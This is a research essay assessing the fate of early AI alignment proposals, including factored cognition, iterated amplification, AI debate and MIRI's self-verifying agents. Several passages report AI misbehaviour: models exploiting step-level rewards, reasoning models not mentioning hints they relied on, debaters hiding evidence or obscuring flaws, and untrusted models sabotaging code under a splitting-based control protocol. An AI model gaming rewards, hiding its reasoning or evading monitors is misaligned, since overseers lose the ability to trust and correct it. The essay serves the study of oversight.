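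In 2022 Ought presented Elicit as a practical form of the same idea. To find out whether a medical trial was double-blind, for example, the software could check whether there was a placebo, which it could do by checking whether a particular paragraph mentions one. Ought expected a system made of small parts with known functions to be easier to check than one large network trained only on its final results. By then about 10,000 people used Elicit each month, which is good evidence that it was useful but little evidence about whether judges can catch a malicious expert.

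Critics thought the experiments had failed for a predictable reason. They argued that companies are bad at dividing up thinking, despite always having had a strong incentive to do it. Ten engineers can design something better than one can, but only if they constantly explain their work to each other, until they all understand much of the whole design. A hundred engineers with a tenth of the time each, the critics said, would produce nothing. Some added that in a very large hierarchy, persuasive errors would spread upwards more easily than facts that sounded dull.

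Christiano and colleagues had already given reasons to expect copies of a model to work together better than people do. The copies have no careers to protect and don't have to work at the same time, and they only need to do slightly better together than one copy does alone to produce something worth learning from. Defenders of Ought also pointed out that it had chosen unusually hard cases and had always expected to automate much of the splitting.

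Much of this dispute depends on why organisations are so bad at dividing up thinking. Identical copies would largely avoid the problem if its main cause is that people want different things, but they would struggle too if the main cause is the difficulty of explaining part of a problem to somebody who hasn't seen the rest. The Relay participants all wanted to solve the puzzle and still found each other's notes hard to use, which supports the critics.

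Later experience with language models gives the defenders more support. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that a research assistant in which a lead model assigns searches to several helper models did 90% better than a single model on an internal test. But each helper could read far more than 650 characters, and Anthropic said the design suited tasks with independent parts and was a poor fit for most programming.

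### Summarising books

OpenAI came closer than Ought to training a model on tasks split into parts. In 2021 Jeff Wu, Long Ouyang and colleagues, including Christiano and Leike, taught versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels, which were much too long for the model to read at once. The software cut a book into passages. The model summarised each passage, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary was left. People wrote or compared summaries at each stage, and needed to read only the short text being summarised.

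OpenAI had people read 40 popular books from 2020 and rate the summaries out of 7. Summaries written by people averaged about 6. The best model scored 6 in 5% of cases and 5 in about 15%, so most of its summaries were clearly worse than human ones. They often read like lists of events, perhaps because a model that sees only one passage can't identify which details will matter 200 pages later. The judges of the film reviews had a similar problem.

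OpenAI's book-summarising project used amplification with real human feedback on a task that takes a person many hours to check. But a fixed rule split up the task, so nobody had to learn how to divide a question, and OpenAI left out the distillation step that would have taught the model to summarise a book directly. The project also had a personal link to Ought, which had thanked Wu for help with GPT-2 and Ouyang for regular feedback on its experiments.

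In 2019, Ought had itself trained GPT-2 to split questions, but the model did not do this well enough for IDA. Ought's system took questions such as "Which school attended by Ernest Rutherford was founded last?", broke them into simpler ones, looked up the answers on Google and combined them. It got about 30% of such questions right. On estimation problems, such as how many cells there are in a tiny frog, the model's splits matched the human ones in only 15% of steps.

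Current models can read an entire novel at once, so they no longer need to split it into parts to summarize it. But a person checking the summary must still either work from smaller parts or read the whole book.

### Did reasoning models overtake IDA?

Today's reasoning models write out long chains of steps before they answer, train on their own solutions, and use more computation on harder questions. Evans and colleagues wanted all of this in 2019, but most of it seems to have originated elsewhere.

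Step-by-step reasoning became popular in 2022, when researchers at Google showed language models a few worked solutions before asking them a new question. On one set of school mathematics problems, this raised their largest model's score from 18% to 57%. The researchers credited a 2017 project in which models learned to explain their answers to word problems. Evans and colleagues had also listed that project as related work, so the resemblance comes more from a shared source than from direct influence.

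In STaR, a method from 2022, a model writes out solutions, trains on those that reach the right answer, and repeats. Because it needs an answer key, STaR is closer to expert iteration, a 2017 method for board games, than to iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). Christiano and colleagues had described expert iteration as very similar to IDA, except that IDA has no outside measure of success.

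OpenAI's o1 made extra computation at answer time a standard feature in September 2024. OpenAI used RL to train it to reason at length, and it did better the longer it reasoned. This achieved the main aim of the adaptive computation project without splitting questions into separate ones. OpenAI has published little about how it developed o1, but several people who had worked on IDA had been at the company, so IDA may have influenced it.

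Process supervision, which gives a model feedback on each step of its reasoning and not only on the result, more plausibly descends from factored cognition. Ought advocated it in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. In 2022 Jonathan Uesato, who had led the work on decoupled approval, and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two kinds of feedback on school mathematics. Both produced about as many correct answers, but models given feedback on the result alone reached more of them through faulty reasoning. Ought counted Uesato among the researchers interested in factored cognition.

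OpenAI followed in 2023 with 800,000 human labels for individual steps in solutions. A model trained on these labels picked a correct solution for 78% of a set of competition problems, compared with 72% for a model trained on final answers. The labelers could see the rest of the solution when they judged each step, so this was not factored cognition in Ought's sense. Rewarding individual steps has also become less favoured since. DeepSeek tried it for its R1 model and gave up, partly because steps are hard to define and partly because the model could exploit the rewards.

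#### What happened to the safety aim

Reasoning models now have most of the capabilities that IDA was meant to produce, but IDA's safety argument does not apply to them. In IDA, a person would have shown the model how to split each kind of question and combine the answers, and the model would have learned from those examples what people want. Reasoning models learn mainly from whether the final answer passes a check. This training does not require the steps to be ones a person would approve of. It also works best on tasks that can be checked automatically, whereas Christiano designed IDA for tasks that can't.

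People can inspect a model's written reasoning, but it is an incomplete record. In 2025 Anthropic put hints in questions and found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned it 25% of the time. DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. IDA would not necessarily have done better. Its finished model answers in a single step, and Christiano and colleagues expected it to find shortcuts unlike anything in its training examples. In this respect, a reasoning model is easier to inspect than the system they had in mind.

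Some researchers have since returned to splitting problems to supervise models that may be trying to cause harm. In 2025 Aaron Sandoval and Cody Rushing had a weaker, trusted model divide programming problems into parts, and a stronger, untrusted model solve each part without seeing the others. This made sabotage easier to catch. Seeing only a small piece of a problem makes it hard to work out what to do, which was Ought's main difficulty but here hinders a saboteur. However, the trusted model has to be good enough to divide the problem, and the method was tried on self-contained exercises, not on the large, tangled tasks where supervision is hardest.

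### Verdicts

All three of the 2019 projects were probably never started, but this is uncertain. A student's attempt or an internal experiment would be easy to miss, and Saunders's change to the code might count as a start on adaptive computation. Reasoning models have overtaken the projects on mathematics and adaptive computation. Program interpretation became much less useful once language models could write and run ordinary programs, which takes less computation and is more exact than imitating each step.

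Neither Ought's experiments nor OpenAI's book summaries are among the sixteen projects. Ought **started and dropped** its tests of factored cognition before they could show whether the idea works. IDA was **built in changed form** for OpenAI's book summaries, which split the task in a fixed way and left out distillation.

The problem was well chosen, since people still have no reliable way to check work that is too large or difficult for them, but the projects did little to solve it. Ought's most useful contribution was probably its detailed record of the mistakes judges make when they see too little. Anyone who now splits up work for human or AI reviewers could use that record.

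## What came of debate between AI systems?

Splitting a question into pieces takes a lot of work because somebody has to answer every piece. Debate avoids most of that work because a person examines only the piece on which the two AI systems finally disagree. Ought's games with one honest and one malicious expert were a version of this idea.

### The rules of the game

The simplest version, which Irving and colleagues described in 2018, has four steps:

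1. Two agents see a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A person reads the debate and decides which agent said the most useful true thing.
4. That agent wins and the other loses.

The agents learn by playing against each other many times, as Go programs do. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate.

In their example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge might not have thought of the passport, but can easily follow the exchange.

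Refuting a lie may be easier than lying because a liar must keep a false story consistent with everything the judge can check, while the opponent needs to expose only one flaw. Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show whether this holds in a given setting. It would not hold if the lie were appealing and the refutation too complicated for the judge to follow.

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need. Suppose Alice claims there are 7 prime numbers up to 16, when there are 6. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and Bob picks a half where she is lying.

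| Range in dispute | Alice's claim | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 4 primes in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9 to 16 | 1 prime in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13 to 16 | 1 prime in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15 to 16 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge only has to add up a few small numbers and notice that 15 is 3 × 5. Thirty rounds would be enough for a range of about a billion numbers.

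Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this. A judge limited to quick calculations can check a solution somebody presents, which covers the class of problems called NP. With perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class believed to be much larger. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, such as finding the best move in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. But in the proof, the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half contains the lie.

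### Digits and photographs

Irving and colleagues first tried debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from six randomly chosen pixels of the pen stroke, and on its own it was right 59.4% of the time. In the debate, two agents saw the whole image. The honest agent named the true digit and the liar named another. They took turns revealing one pixel of the stroke until the judge had six, and then the judge chose between the two digits.

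With six pixels, the honest agent won on 88.9% of the images, even though the liar counted as the winner if any of the nine possible lies would have worked. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. When the liar did not have to commit to one digit in advance, and any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, the honest agent won only 74.4% of the games with six pixels and 59.7% of those with four.

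Many of the successful lies worked because the rules let agents reveal only pixels that belonged to the digit. An honest agent could not show the empty space that distinguishes a 5 from an 8.

These agents chose each pixel by simulating 10,000 continuations of the game, with full access to the judge, instead of learning to debate. The test therefore shows that honesty was usually the best strategy in this small game, but not that a trained agent would discover this or that a human judge would do as well.

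Irving and colleagues also built a website where two people could debate whether a photograph hidden from the judge showed a cat or a dog. Each could reveal a single pixel. In informal games the honest player usually won, by forcing the liar to disagree about smaller and smaller parts of the picture. The researchers left formal experiments for later.

### A call for social scientists

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) proposed all-human debates. The main question was whether honesty is the winning strategy for a given task and judge.

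Irving and Askell thought debate would probably amplify a judge's strengths and weaknesses. It would help a judge who can follow an argument and give up a mistaken belief reach better answers than they would alone, but it would reward debaters for exploiting the prejudices of a judge who readily accepts anything that confirms them. They wanted to know how good ordinary people are at judging, whether practice helps, and whether some people are "superjudges", like the amateur forecasters who consistently beat professionals at predicting world events.

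The researchers were cautious about the photograph game. A judge could ruin it by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, because this is easy for someone looking at a real picture and hard for a human liar. An AI system might be able to invent details that quickly. The researchers preferred debates between experts before a layperson, and had tried a few on theoretical computer science. In one, the judge misunderstood the question and believed the liar. In another, the judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who read the transcript identified the honest debater.

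Experiments like these need careful design, and most AI safety researchers had no training in it. OpenAI announced that it was starting the research and hiring full-time social scientists. By the second half of 2019 it had a team working on human debates. The main researchers were Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving. It is unclear whether OpenAI hired anyone specifically as a social scientist. In the following years, perhaps one or two jobs of this kind opened each year across all organisations.

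### OpenAI's physics debates

*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates about short but confusing physics problems. For example, does the water level rise, fall or stay the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts? One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

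At first, the debaters wrote whatever they liked, and the team planned to show the transcripts to large numbers of online workers and compare the results statistically. It dropped this plan when even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate could not reliably find the truth. The team then looked for ways debaters could cheat and changed the rules to prevent them. The table combines rule changes from this write-up and a later one.

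| What the dishonest debater did | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| Dodged questions and steered away from weak points | Each round deals with one disputed claim, and the final round decides the debate |
| Used the same phrase in two senses | The opponent may cross-examine an earlier copy of the debater |
| Kept returning to the same pointless question | Choosing the next claim costs a debater a small part of their score |
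| Made true statements that together gave a false impression | Debaters may dispute whether the statements support the answer |

Cross-examination was the most original of these changes. In the ice problem, a dishonest debater could use "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone in one part of the argument and the ice with its air bubble in another. Asking what the phrase meant didn't help, because the debater would choose whichever meaning was convenient then. With AI debaters, one can save a copy of the system when it makes a statement and later question that copy, which doesn't know how the debate continued. A liar then has to stick to one meaning or risk an obvious contradiction. With human debaters, the team imitated this by going back to an earlier point in the debate and replaying it.

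### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described a different trick, for which the team had no remedy. They found that a dishonest debater can often build a long argument that contains a fatal mistake, without either debater knowing where it is.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is false. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong, but can only say that each step has a 0.1% chance of being the mistake. If the judge checks ten steps at random, there is a 99% chance that all ten are correct. A sound argument of the same length looks almost the same to the judge, and a dishonest opponent can also claim that it has a mistake somewhere without saying where.

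One example is RSA-2048, a number that nobody has managed to factorise. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but a liar can claim that it has no factors below some number X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who could always tell which one could factorise the number. In the game with 16 numbers, Bob could find the lie because he could check every number himself.

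Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to fool anyone, since a judge can see that testing a number is much easier than factorising it. The physics arguments worried them more because, as far as they could tell, they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had studied, and these looked no different from honest ones. They concluded that debate can be trusted only when an argument is short enough to search for mistakes, or robust enough that a few mistakes would not overturn it. They believed many important decisions have no such argument behind them. An expert may be right because of long experience but unable to spell out the reasons in steps a layperson could check.

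Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that perfect play might require impossible amounts of computation. The human debates showed that people arguing about ordinary physics could run into the same general difficulty. The evidence was informal, though. Barnes told Daniel Filan (2021) that "experiments is a slightly strong word" for what the team had done, and that the team had not robustly shown that the trick works. Even so, Barnes considered debate significantly less powerful than the team had hoped, and had stopped working on it by then.

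### Does debate help people who haven't read the text?

Researchers at New York University ran the next human experiments, using reading comprehension. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Samuel Bowman, who worked on all of these experiments, credits the 2018 paper as a main source of this line of research.

The first results were negative. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), by Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, people who knew a long text wrote one argument for the right answer to a question and one for a wrong answer. Reading both did not help judges who had not read the full text. The team then added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), but judges still did about as well with the arguments as without them.

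Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, got a better result. Their 19 participants included 12 undergraduates from the university's debate team. The debaters read a science-fiction story of about 28,000 characters, while the judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. To discourage hasty or endless debates, each judge received a score of

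$$\log_2(p) - 0.05\,t,$$

where $p$ is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge prolonged the debate. A judge who reached 80% after prolonging the debate three times would score −0.47. One who had been misled and gave the right answer only 5% would score −4.47.

Michael and colleagues compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge talks to a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. In nearly half of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had overlooked an important argument or piece of evidence. In about half of the consultancies they got wrong, the expert had hidden the relevant evidence. The researchers took this as a sign that more skilled debaters would make debate better and consultancy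 worse.

This study may have succeeded where the earlier ones had not for several reasons, including practised debaters, longer exchanges and judges who could ask questions. Debate helps less when judges can see the passage, so some of its advantage in these experiments probably comes from debaters finding the right quotations. A consultant who lies half the time is also a weak baseline. Still, the judges had almost no idea of the answer beforehand, so 84% accuracy is far better than guessing.

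### Language models as debaters

When Michael and colleagues replaced the human debaters with GPT-4, debate did no better than consultancy. Within months, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) reported better results, also using stories that the judge could not read. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debates between language models, compared with 60% without any debate. For weaker language models acting as judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

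In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind (2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and programming. Debate beat consultancy on all of them when the consultant had to defend an answer chosen at random. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed when the judge could see everything. This difference matters because the original goal was to supervise systems that think better than their judges, and hiding a text from the judge was only a substitute for that advantage.

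#### Training models to win

None of these tests trained the debaters by having them play against each other, as the 2018 proposal required. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained them this way, with a language model as the judge. It also compared debate with fairer baselines than a single consultant. In the table, "two consultants" means the judge reads the case for each answer, but the consultants do not respond to each other.

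| What the judge read | Accuracy, easier questions | Accuracy, harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| One consultant | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Two consultants, judged separately and then combined | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Two consultants, read together | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate was nine points more accurate than a single consultant on both the easier and the harder questions. Hearing both sides accounted for almost all of this gain on the easier questions and about five points of it on the harder ones, where the debate itself added less than four. Debates with one turn were as accurate as those with two.

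#### When a critic is useful

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, reached a similar conclusion with newer models. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it, without either having to defend an answer it had assessed as false. A weaker model, which could see the whole problem, then judged whether the solution was correct.

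Debate helped in three of the five pairs of models tested. In those three, the judges' scores, which gave equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, were 7 to 16 points higher than with consultancy, mostly because the judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairs, the critic was hardly better than the judge at spotting mistakes, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but this pattern would explain why earlier results varied so much.

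Rebuttals made no measurable difference. One independent critique provided nearly all the benefit of debate with fewer resources, so the useful part of debate is very similar to the model-written critiques that OpenAI had already developed.

The experiments so far don't fit well with the original theory, in which debate is powerful because a long exchange leads the judge to the one step that matters. They mostly show the value of a second opinion. The tasks may have been too short to need a long exchange, since a judge who can read a whole solution doesn't need many rounds to find the mistake. The theory would be more relevant to checking something like a very large change to a program, which nobody has time to read in full.

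### An answer to obfuscated arguments

Irving continued to work on the theory, later at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. An earlier result from 2024 had avoided obfuscated arguments by making the debaters write out the full argument, but this gives up the main advantage of debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed new rules that keep debates short:

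1. The prover, Alice, answers a question and breaks the case for her answer into smaller claims.
2. The estimator, Bob, says how likely each claim is to be true. He doesn't have to find the false one.
3. Alice picks one claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat this with the chosen claim until it is small enough for a person to judge. Alice earns more the further off Bob was, provided she named the right direction.

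Suppose Alice's argument has ten claims, one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Under the old rules, Bob has to guess which claim is false, and he is wrong nine times out of ten. If each claim splits into ten more, his chance of tracing the mistake through three levels is one in a thousand. Under the new rules, he gives each claim a 90% chance of being true and says that one of them is false. Alice will probably pick a true claim, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points, and she earns very little. To earn more, she would have to know something about the mistake that Bob doesn't.

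Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice cannot exploit on average, using not much more computation than she does. The guarantee that honest arguments win is more limited. Bob can attack a sound argument by calling many of its steps slightly doubtful, so the argument has to be *stable*. If each claim has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong, then

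$$P(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\epsilon$$

for some small number $\rho$. For example, suppose 80 out of 120 studies find that a drug works. To remove the majority, 20 of the 80 would have to be wrong, so each would need a 25% chance of error, and $\rho$ is 4. If a conclusion depends on all of 100 steps, a 1% chance of error in each can be enough to overturn it, so $\rho$ is 100.

An honest prover with an unstable argument will lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their rules can't distinguish such an argument from an obfuscated one, and they consider it safer to reject both. The prover must also know whether each of the smaller claims is true, which excludes much of the intuitive knowledge that worried Barnes and Christiano.

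The proof's bounds are also discouraging for practical use. An honest prover is guaranteed an average reward of only $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the number of levels. With three levels, that is 1/256 for $\rho = 4$ and 1/10,000 for $\rho = 10$, which would be hard to detect in noisy training. The limit on Bob's computation grows with $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of claims in each step. That factor is about 33,000 for five claims and a billion for ten. These are worst-case limits, and real systems might do much better, but nobody appears to have trained models under these rules. In July 2026 the team published a correction to the main theorem, which had originally defined stability incorrectly.

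Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have also worked out how debate might support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Buhl and colleagues (2025) assumed that debate gives a trustworthy training signal and listed what else would have to be true. For example, training would have to explore enough strategies, and researchers would have to solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that even honest debaters could disclose information they should keep private.

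None of the experiments described here involved training a model for public use. In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues still called debate a potential alternative to the human and AI feedback that developers rely on.

### Was debate proposed too early?

The first of these tests with language models as debaters came five years after the proposal. By then OpenAI's original team had broken up, and other groups did most of the work. If everyone had waited until 2023, they could have run in weeks the kind of debates that took the human teams months.

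The human debates still revealed the problem of obfuscated arguments, and gave theorists something specific to solve, before anyone had spent much money on training models to debate. Such arguments are a difficulty for any debater with limited computing power, human or artificial, so the finding remained relevant when the technology changed. The controlled experiments with people are less relevant now, because their results depended on the skill of the debaters and on what the judge could read.

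### Verdicts

Debate between trained AI systems was **built in changed form**. Models have learned by self-play to win debates in ordinary language, and people have judged debates between models, but in the training experiment the judge was a language model. Debate often helps a weaker judge, though apparently more because the judge hears a second opinion than because of the long exchange that was supposed to make debate powerful. Supervising work that people can't check, the problem debate is meant to address, has become more important since 2018, but there is no evidence yet that debate has made any deployed system safer.

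Of the two smaller projects from 2018, the photograph debates were **started and dropped** after informal games on the website. The other, a test of whether longer debates reduce bias, was probably **never started**, although Irving and Askell suggested it again in 2019.

The experiments with people in every role were **built as proposed**, first informally at OpenAI and then under controlled conditions at New York University. Their most valuable result was a reason to doubt debate, the method they were meant to support. They were far smaller than the research programme Irving and Askell had imagined, and most of the questions the two raised about how to choose and train good judges are still open.

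## Why did MIRI's software projects stop?

In its 2014 agenda, MIRI considered the case where an AI system rewrites itself or builds a more capable successor, and the system, rather than a person, has to determine whether the result will be safe. MIRI proposed only theoretical work, but the agenda led to a small public project to build such a system in a simulated world. From 2017 MIRI also ran a much larger software programme in private. Neither project is known to have reached its goal.

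### Why a program can't simply trust its successor

Soares and Fallenstein compared a military drone with an artificial general. Engineers could use existing methods to verify that the drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but a general has to invent strategies that nobody foresaw. An agent that builds a smarter successor faces the same difficulty, because the successor wouldn't be smarter if the agent could work out everything it would do. The agent can only reason abstractly about how the successor makes decisions. MIRI calls this Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge.

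The obvious argument is that the successor acts only on what it can prove, that it uses the same rules of proof as its parent, and that those rules are sound. Mathematical logic rules this argument out. Let $T$ be the agent's theory, meaning its axioms and rules of proof. If $\vdash$ stands for "proves" and $\Box_T\varphi$ for the statement "$T$ proves $\varphi$", the agent needs

$$T \vdash \Box_T\varphi \Rightarrow \varphi$$

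for every statement $\varphi$ about safety. Suppose $\varphi$ is the false statement $0=1$. The formula then amounts to a proof that $T$ never proves $0=1$, so $T$ would have proved its own consistency. Gödel showed that a sufficiently strong theory can do this only if it is inconsistent, and an inconsistent theory can prove anything, including that a disastrous plan is safe.

Löb's theorem extends the result to other statements. $T$ can prove the formula for a given $\varphi$ only if it can prove $\varphi$. The agent can therefore trust its successor's proof of a conclusion only if it could have proved that conclusion itself, so this trust is of no use to it.

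MIRI's researchers wanted to overcome this obstacle for a design called the suggester-verifier:

1. The suggester, a sophisticated program that nobody has to trust, proposes an action and a proof that the action is no worse than a default.
2. The verifier, a simple program that people can check thoroughly, examines the proof.
3. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise it takes the default.

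The proposed action may be to replace the agent's own program. The suggester must then prove that a successor of the same design will act safely, and that proof requires the principle that Löb's theorem rules out.

One partial solution, descending trust, gives each successor a slightly weaker theory:

$$T_{100} \vdash \Box_{T_{99}}\varphi \Rightarrow \varphi, \qquad T_{99} \vdash \Box_{T_{98}}\varphi \Rightarrow \varphi, \qquad \dots$$

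This is consistent, but after 100 replacements the agent has no weaker theory left to trust.

Another, model polymorphism, avoids the countdown. In 2015 Fallenstein and Kumar, in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, explained it with an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file, however often it replaces itself. Let $\text{Safe}(t,v)$ mean that version $v$, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for $t$ updates. The system installs $v$ only if it receives a proof that

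$$\forall t:\; A(t) \Rightarrow \text{Safe}(t,v).$$

Here $A(t)$ is an assumption from set theory, roughly that there are $t$ infinite sets of a special kind, each much larger than the one before. Given such a proof, one can conclude that

$$\forall t:\; A(t+1) \Rightarrow \text{Safe}(t,v).$$

Trusting the proof requires one extra level of assumption, but the old version also has one more update to go than the new one. If $A(3)$ guarantees that every permitted replacement is safe for two updates, it guarantees that the old version is safe for three. The old version therefore meets the same condition that it imposes on its successor, and the successor can impose that condition on its own replacement without using a weaker theory.

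Model polymorphism also avoids the procrastination paradox, in which an agent keeps leaving its goal to its successors and never achieves it. But *Vingean Reflection*, a paper on open problems, says researchers did not consider model polymorphism a complete solution.

### An agent that rewrites itself

These solutions existed only on paper. MIRI's *New paper* explained that Fallenstein worried a purely mathematical approach would give MIRI a poor idea of where the engineering difficulties lay. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore began to implement model polymorphism in HOL4, a theorem prover (a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof).

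HOL4 uses higher-order logic, or HOL. Earlier work by Kumar and others had described this logic inside itself, which gave an "inner" HOL and an "outer" one. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote software that takes a statement in outer HOL, builds its inner counterpart, and proves that the two have the same meaning. If inner HOL proves the statement, one can conclude that it is true, given the assumption about large infinite sets. The software took about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of proof. Some of the difficulties, mainly in handling statements that apply to many types of object at once, had not been apparent from the theory.

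The next step was to build an agent. The Future of Life Institute's grant page for *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* lists $36,750 for Kumar, then at Cambridge, to implement a toy model of agents that reason about changing themselves. The setting was Botworld, a MIRI grid world where robots can build, inspect, destroy and reprogram one another. In *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, Kumar and Fallenstein (2017) described the task as building a Botworld agent that can rewrite itself into a provably safe agent of the same general design. "Safe" could mean something as simple as never letting a particular robot be destroyed.

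By 2017 they had many of the parts but no working agent:

| Part | State in 2017 |
|---|---|
| CakeML, a programming language with a verified implementation | Finished |
| Candle, a theorem prover that verifies itself | In progress |
| Formal description of Botworld, with robots that run CakeML programs | Finished |
| Suggester-verifier | Designed, with a partial proof that it works correctly |
| Library for model polymorphism | In progress |

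One difficulty was how the agent should run its suggester. Ideally it would call the suggester as a separate program, but how to verify a program that calls another was still a research question. Kumar and Fallenstein therefore inserted the suggester's code directly into the agent.

The size of the proofs was another problem, because each one had to refer to an internal copy of Botworld, the agent's goals and all the machinery of model polymorphism. The 2015 software slowed disproportionately as the number of definitions grew. A second version partly solved this by assuming as many definitions as possible.

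Kumar and Fallenstein now described the "eventual project" as finding out how far theorem-proving technology was from such an agent, and improving that technology. They still thought the agent was possible, but estimated that it would take another 4 person-years, on top of the more than 25 that had gone into the prerequisites. Spread over those 4 person-years, the whole grant would have come to about $9,000 for each. By 2026, AI systems could write very long computer-checked proofs, so the remaining proofs would probably take far less time today.

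It is easy to define the destruction of a robot in Botworld, but Kumar and Fallenstein thought it was premature to prove things about real AI systems because nobody could yet specify precisely what such systems should do. Making proofs faster would not solve this problem.

MIRI's theoretical work was also moving away from formal proof. In *2017 Updates and Strategy*, MIRI reported that most of its progress on Vingean reflection had come from methods based on probability, and it predicted only "limited" further progress there in 2017. Kumar and Fallenstein proposed extending the suggester-verifier to reasoning that doesn't rely on proofs. The Botworld agent would have taken several more years to finish, and it would have demonstrated an approach that its supporters already wanted to replace.

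### What happened to the 2016 agenda?

One participant in the discussion *MIRI update and fundraising case* explained that MIRI's machine learning agenda was instead meant for a pessimistic scenario, in which advanced AI would arrive soon and resemble the deep learning of the day. MIRI (2016) planned to divide its time between this agenda and the one from 2014, and assigned half its team to the new work.

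Of the agenda's eight topics, only "mild optimisation", which means pursuing a goal without going to extremes, came with a clear thing to build: the Atari-like games with deliberate glitches. Three others came close:

- **Informed oversight:** Taylor and colleagues took up a suggestion by Paul Christiano to train a system to produce a report along with each action, to help a person judge it. A system that writes stories, for example, would list the works it had copied from. They did not know what such a report should contain in general.
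- **Robust human imitation:** one system would answer questions as a particular person would, while another tried to tell its answers from the real ones.
- **Conservative concepts:** a system asked to make screwdrivers, for example, should make ordinary ones and not extremely tiny ones that technically qualify. Researchers could combine existing methods for finding important features and detecting anomalies, then see where the combination failed.

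The other four topics were mostly questions of theory or general directions, although other researchers turned one of them, impact measures, into working penalties.

MIRI does not appear to have built the glitchy games. In April 2017 it still planned to hire engineers to test ideas related to machine learning, and it advertised for them that month (MIRI, 2017). But it classed most work on the 2016 agenda under "error tolerance" and "value specification", and it predicted the lowest level of progress on its five-point scale for both. By then it was shifting its attention to new research that it did not intend to publish.

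### The private programme

In the same 2017 strategy, MIRI said that advanced AI now seemed likely to arrive sooner than it had thought, and more likely to resemble existing machine learning. MIRI (2018) explained that it nevertheless wanted an alternative to gradient descent, the process of small adjustments that trains neural networks. It believed that systems built on principles similar to those of neural networks would be too opaque to align, even if researchers made them much more robust.

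MIRI's new work had three broad themes. The first was a new foundation for optimisation, a general way for software to search for good solutions in which people could understand and direct the search from the start. The second was finding parts of thinking that could be made transparent. The third was running experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet put into a simulated environment. MIRI wrote much of the code in Haskell, a language popular with programmers who like to reason mathematically about their programs.

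The ideas came from Fallenstein, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Fallenstein had begun an earlier version of the work around 2015. MIRI was confident about the work. It had previously known how to use only a rare kind of mathematician, but now it believed that good engineers from many backgrounds could speed up the research. Nobody involved expected the work to die out soon, and some hoped it would eventually lead to solutions to all the basic problems of alignment.

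MIRI hired accordingly, and one recruit was Edward Kmett, a prominent Haskell developer whose initial funding came from the donor Jaan Tallinn. But MIRI said that his own project, a language for writing complex programs with known properties, was independent of the new programme. The project therefore isn't evidence of what the programme produced.

#### Why MIRI kept the results private

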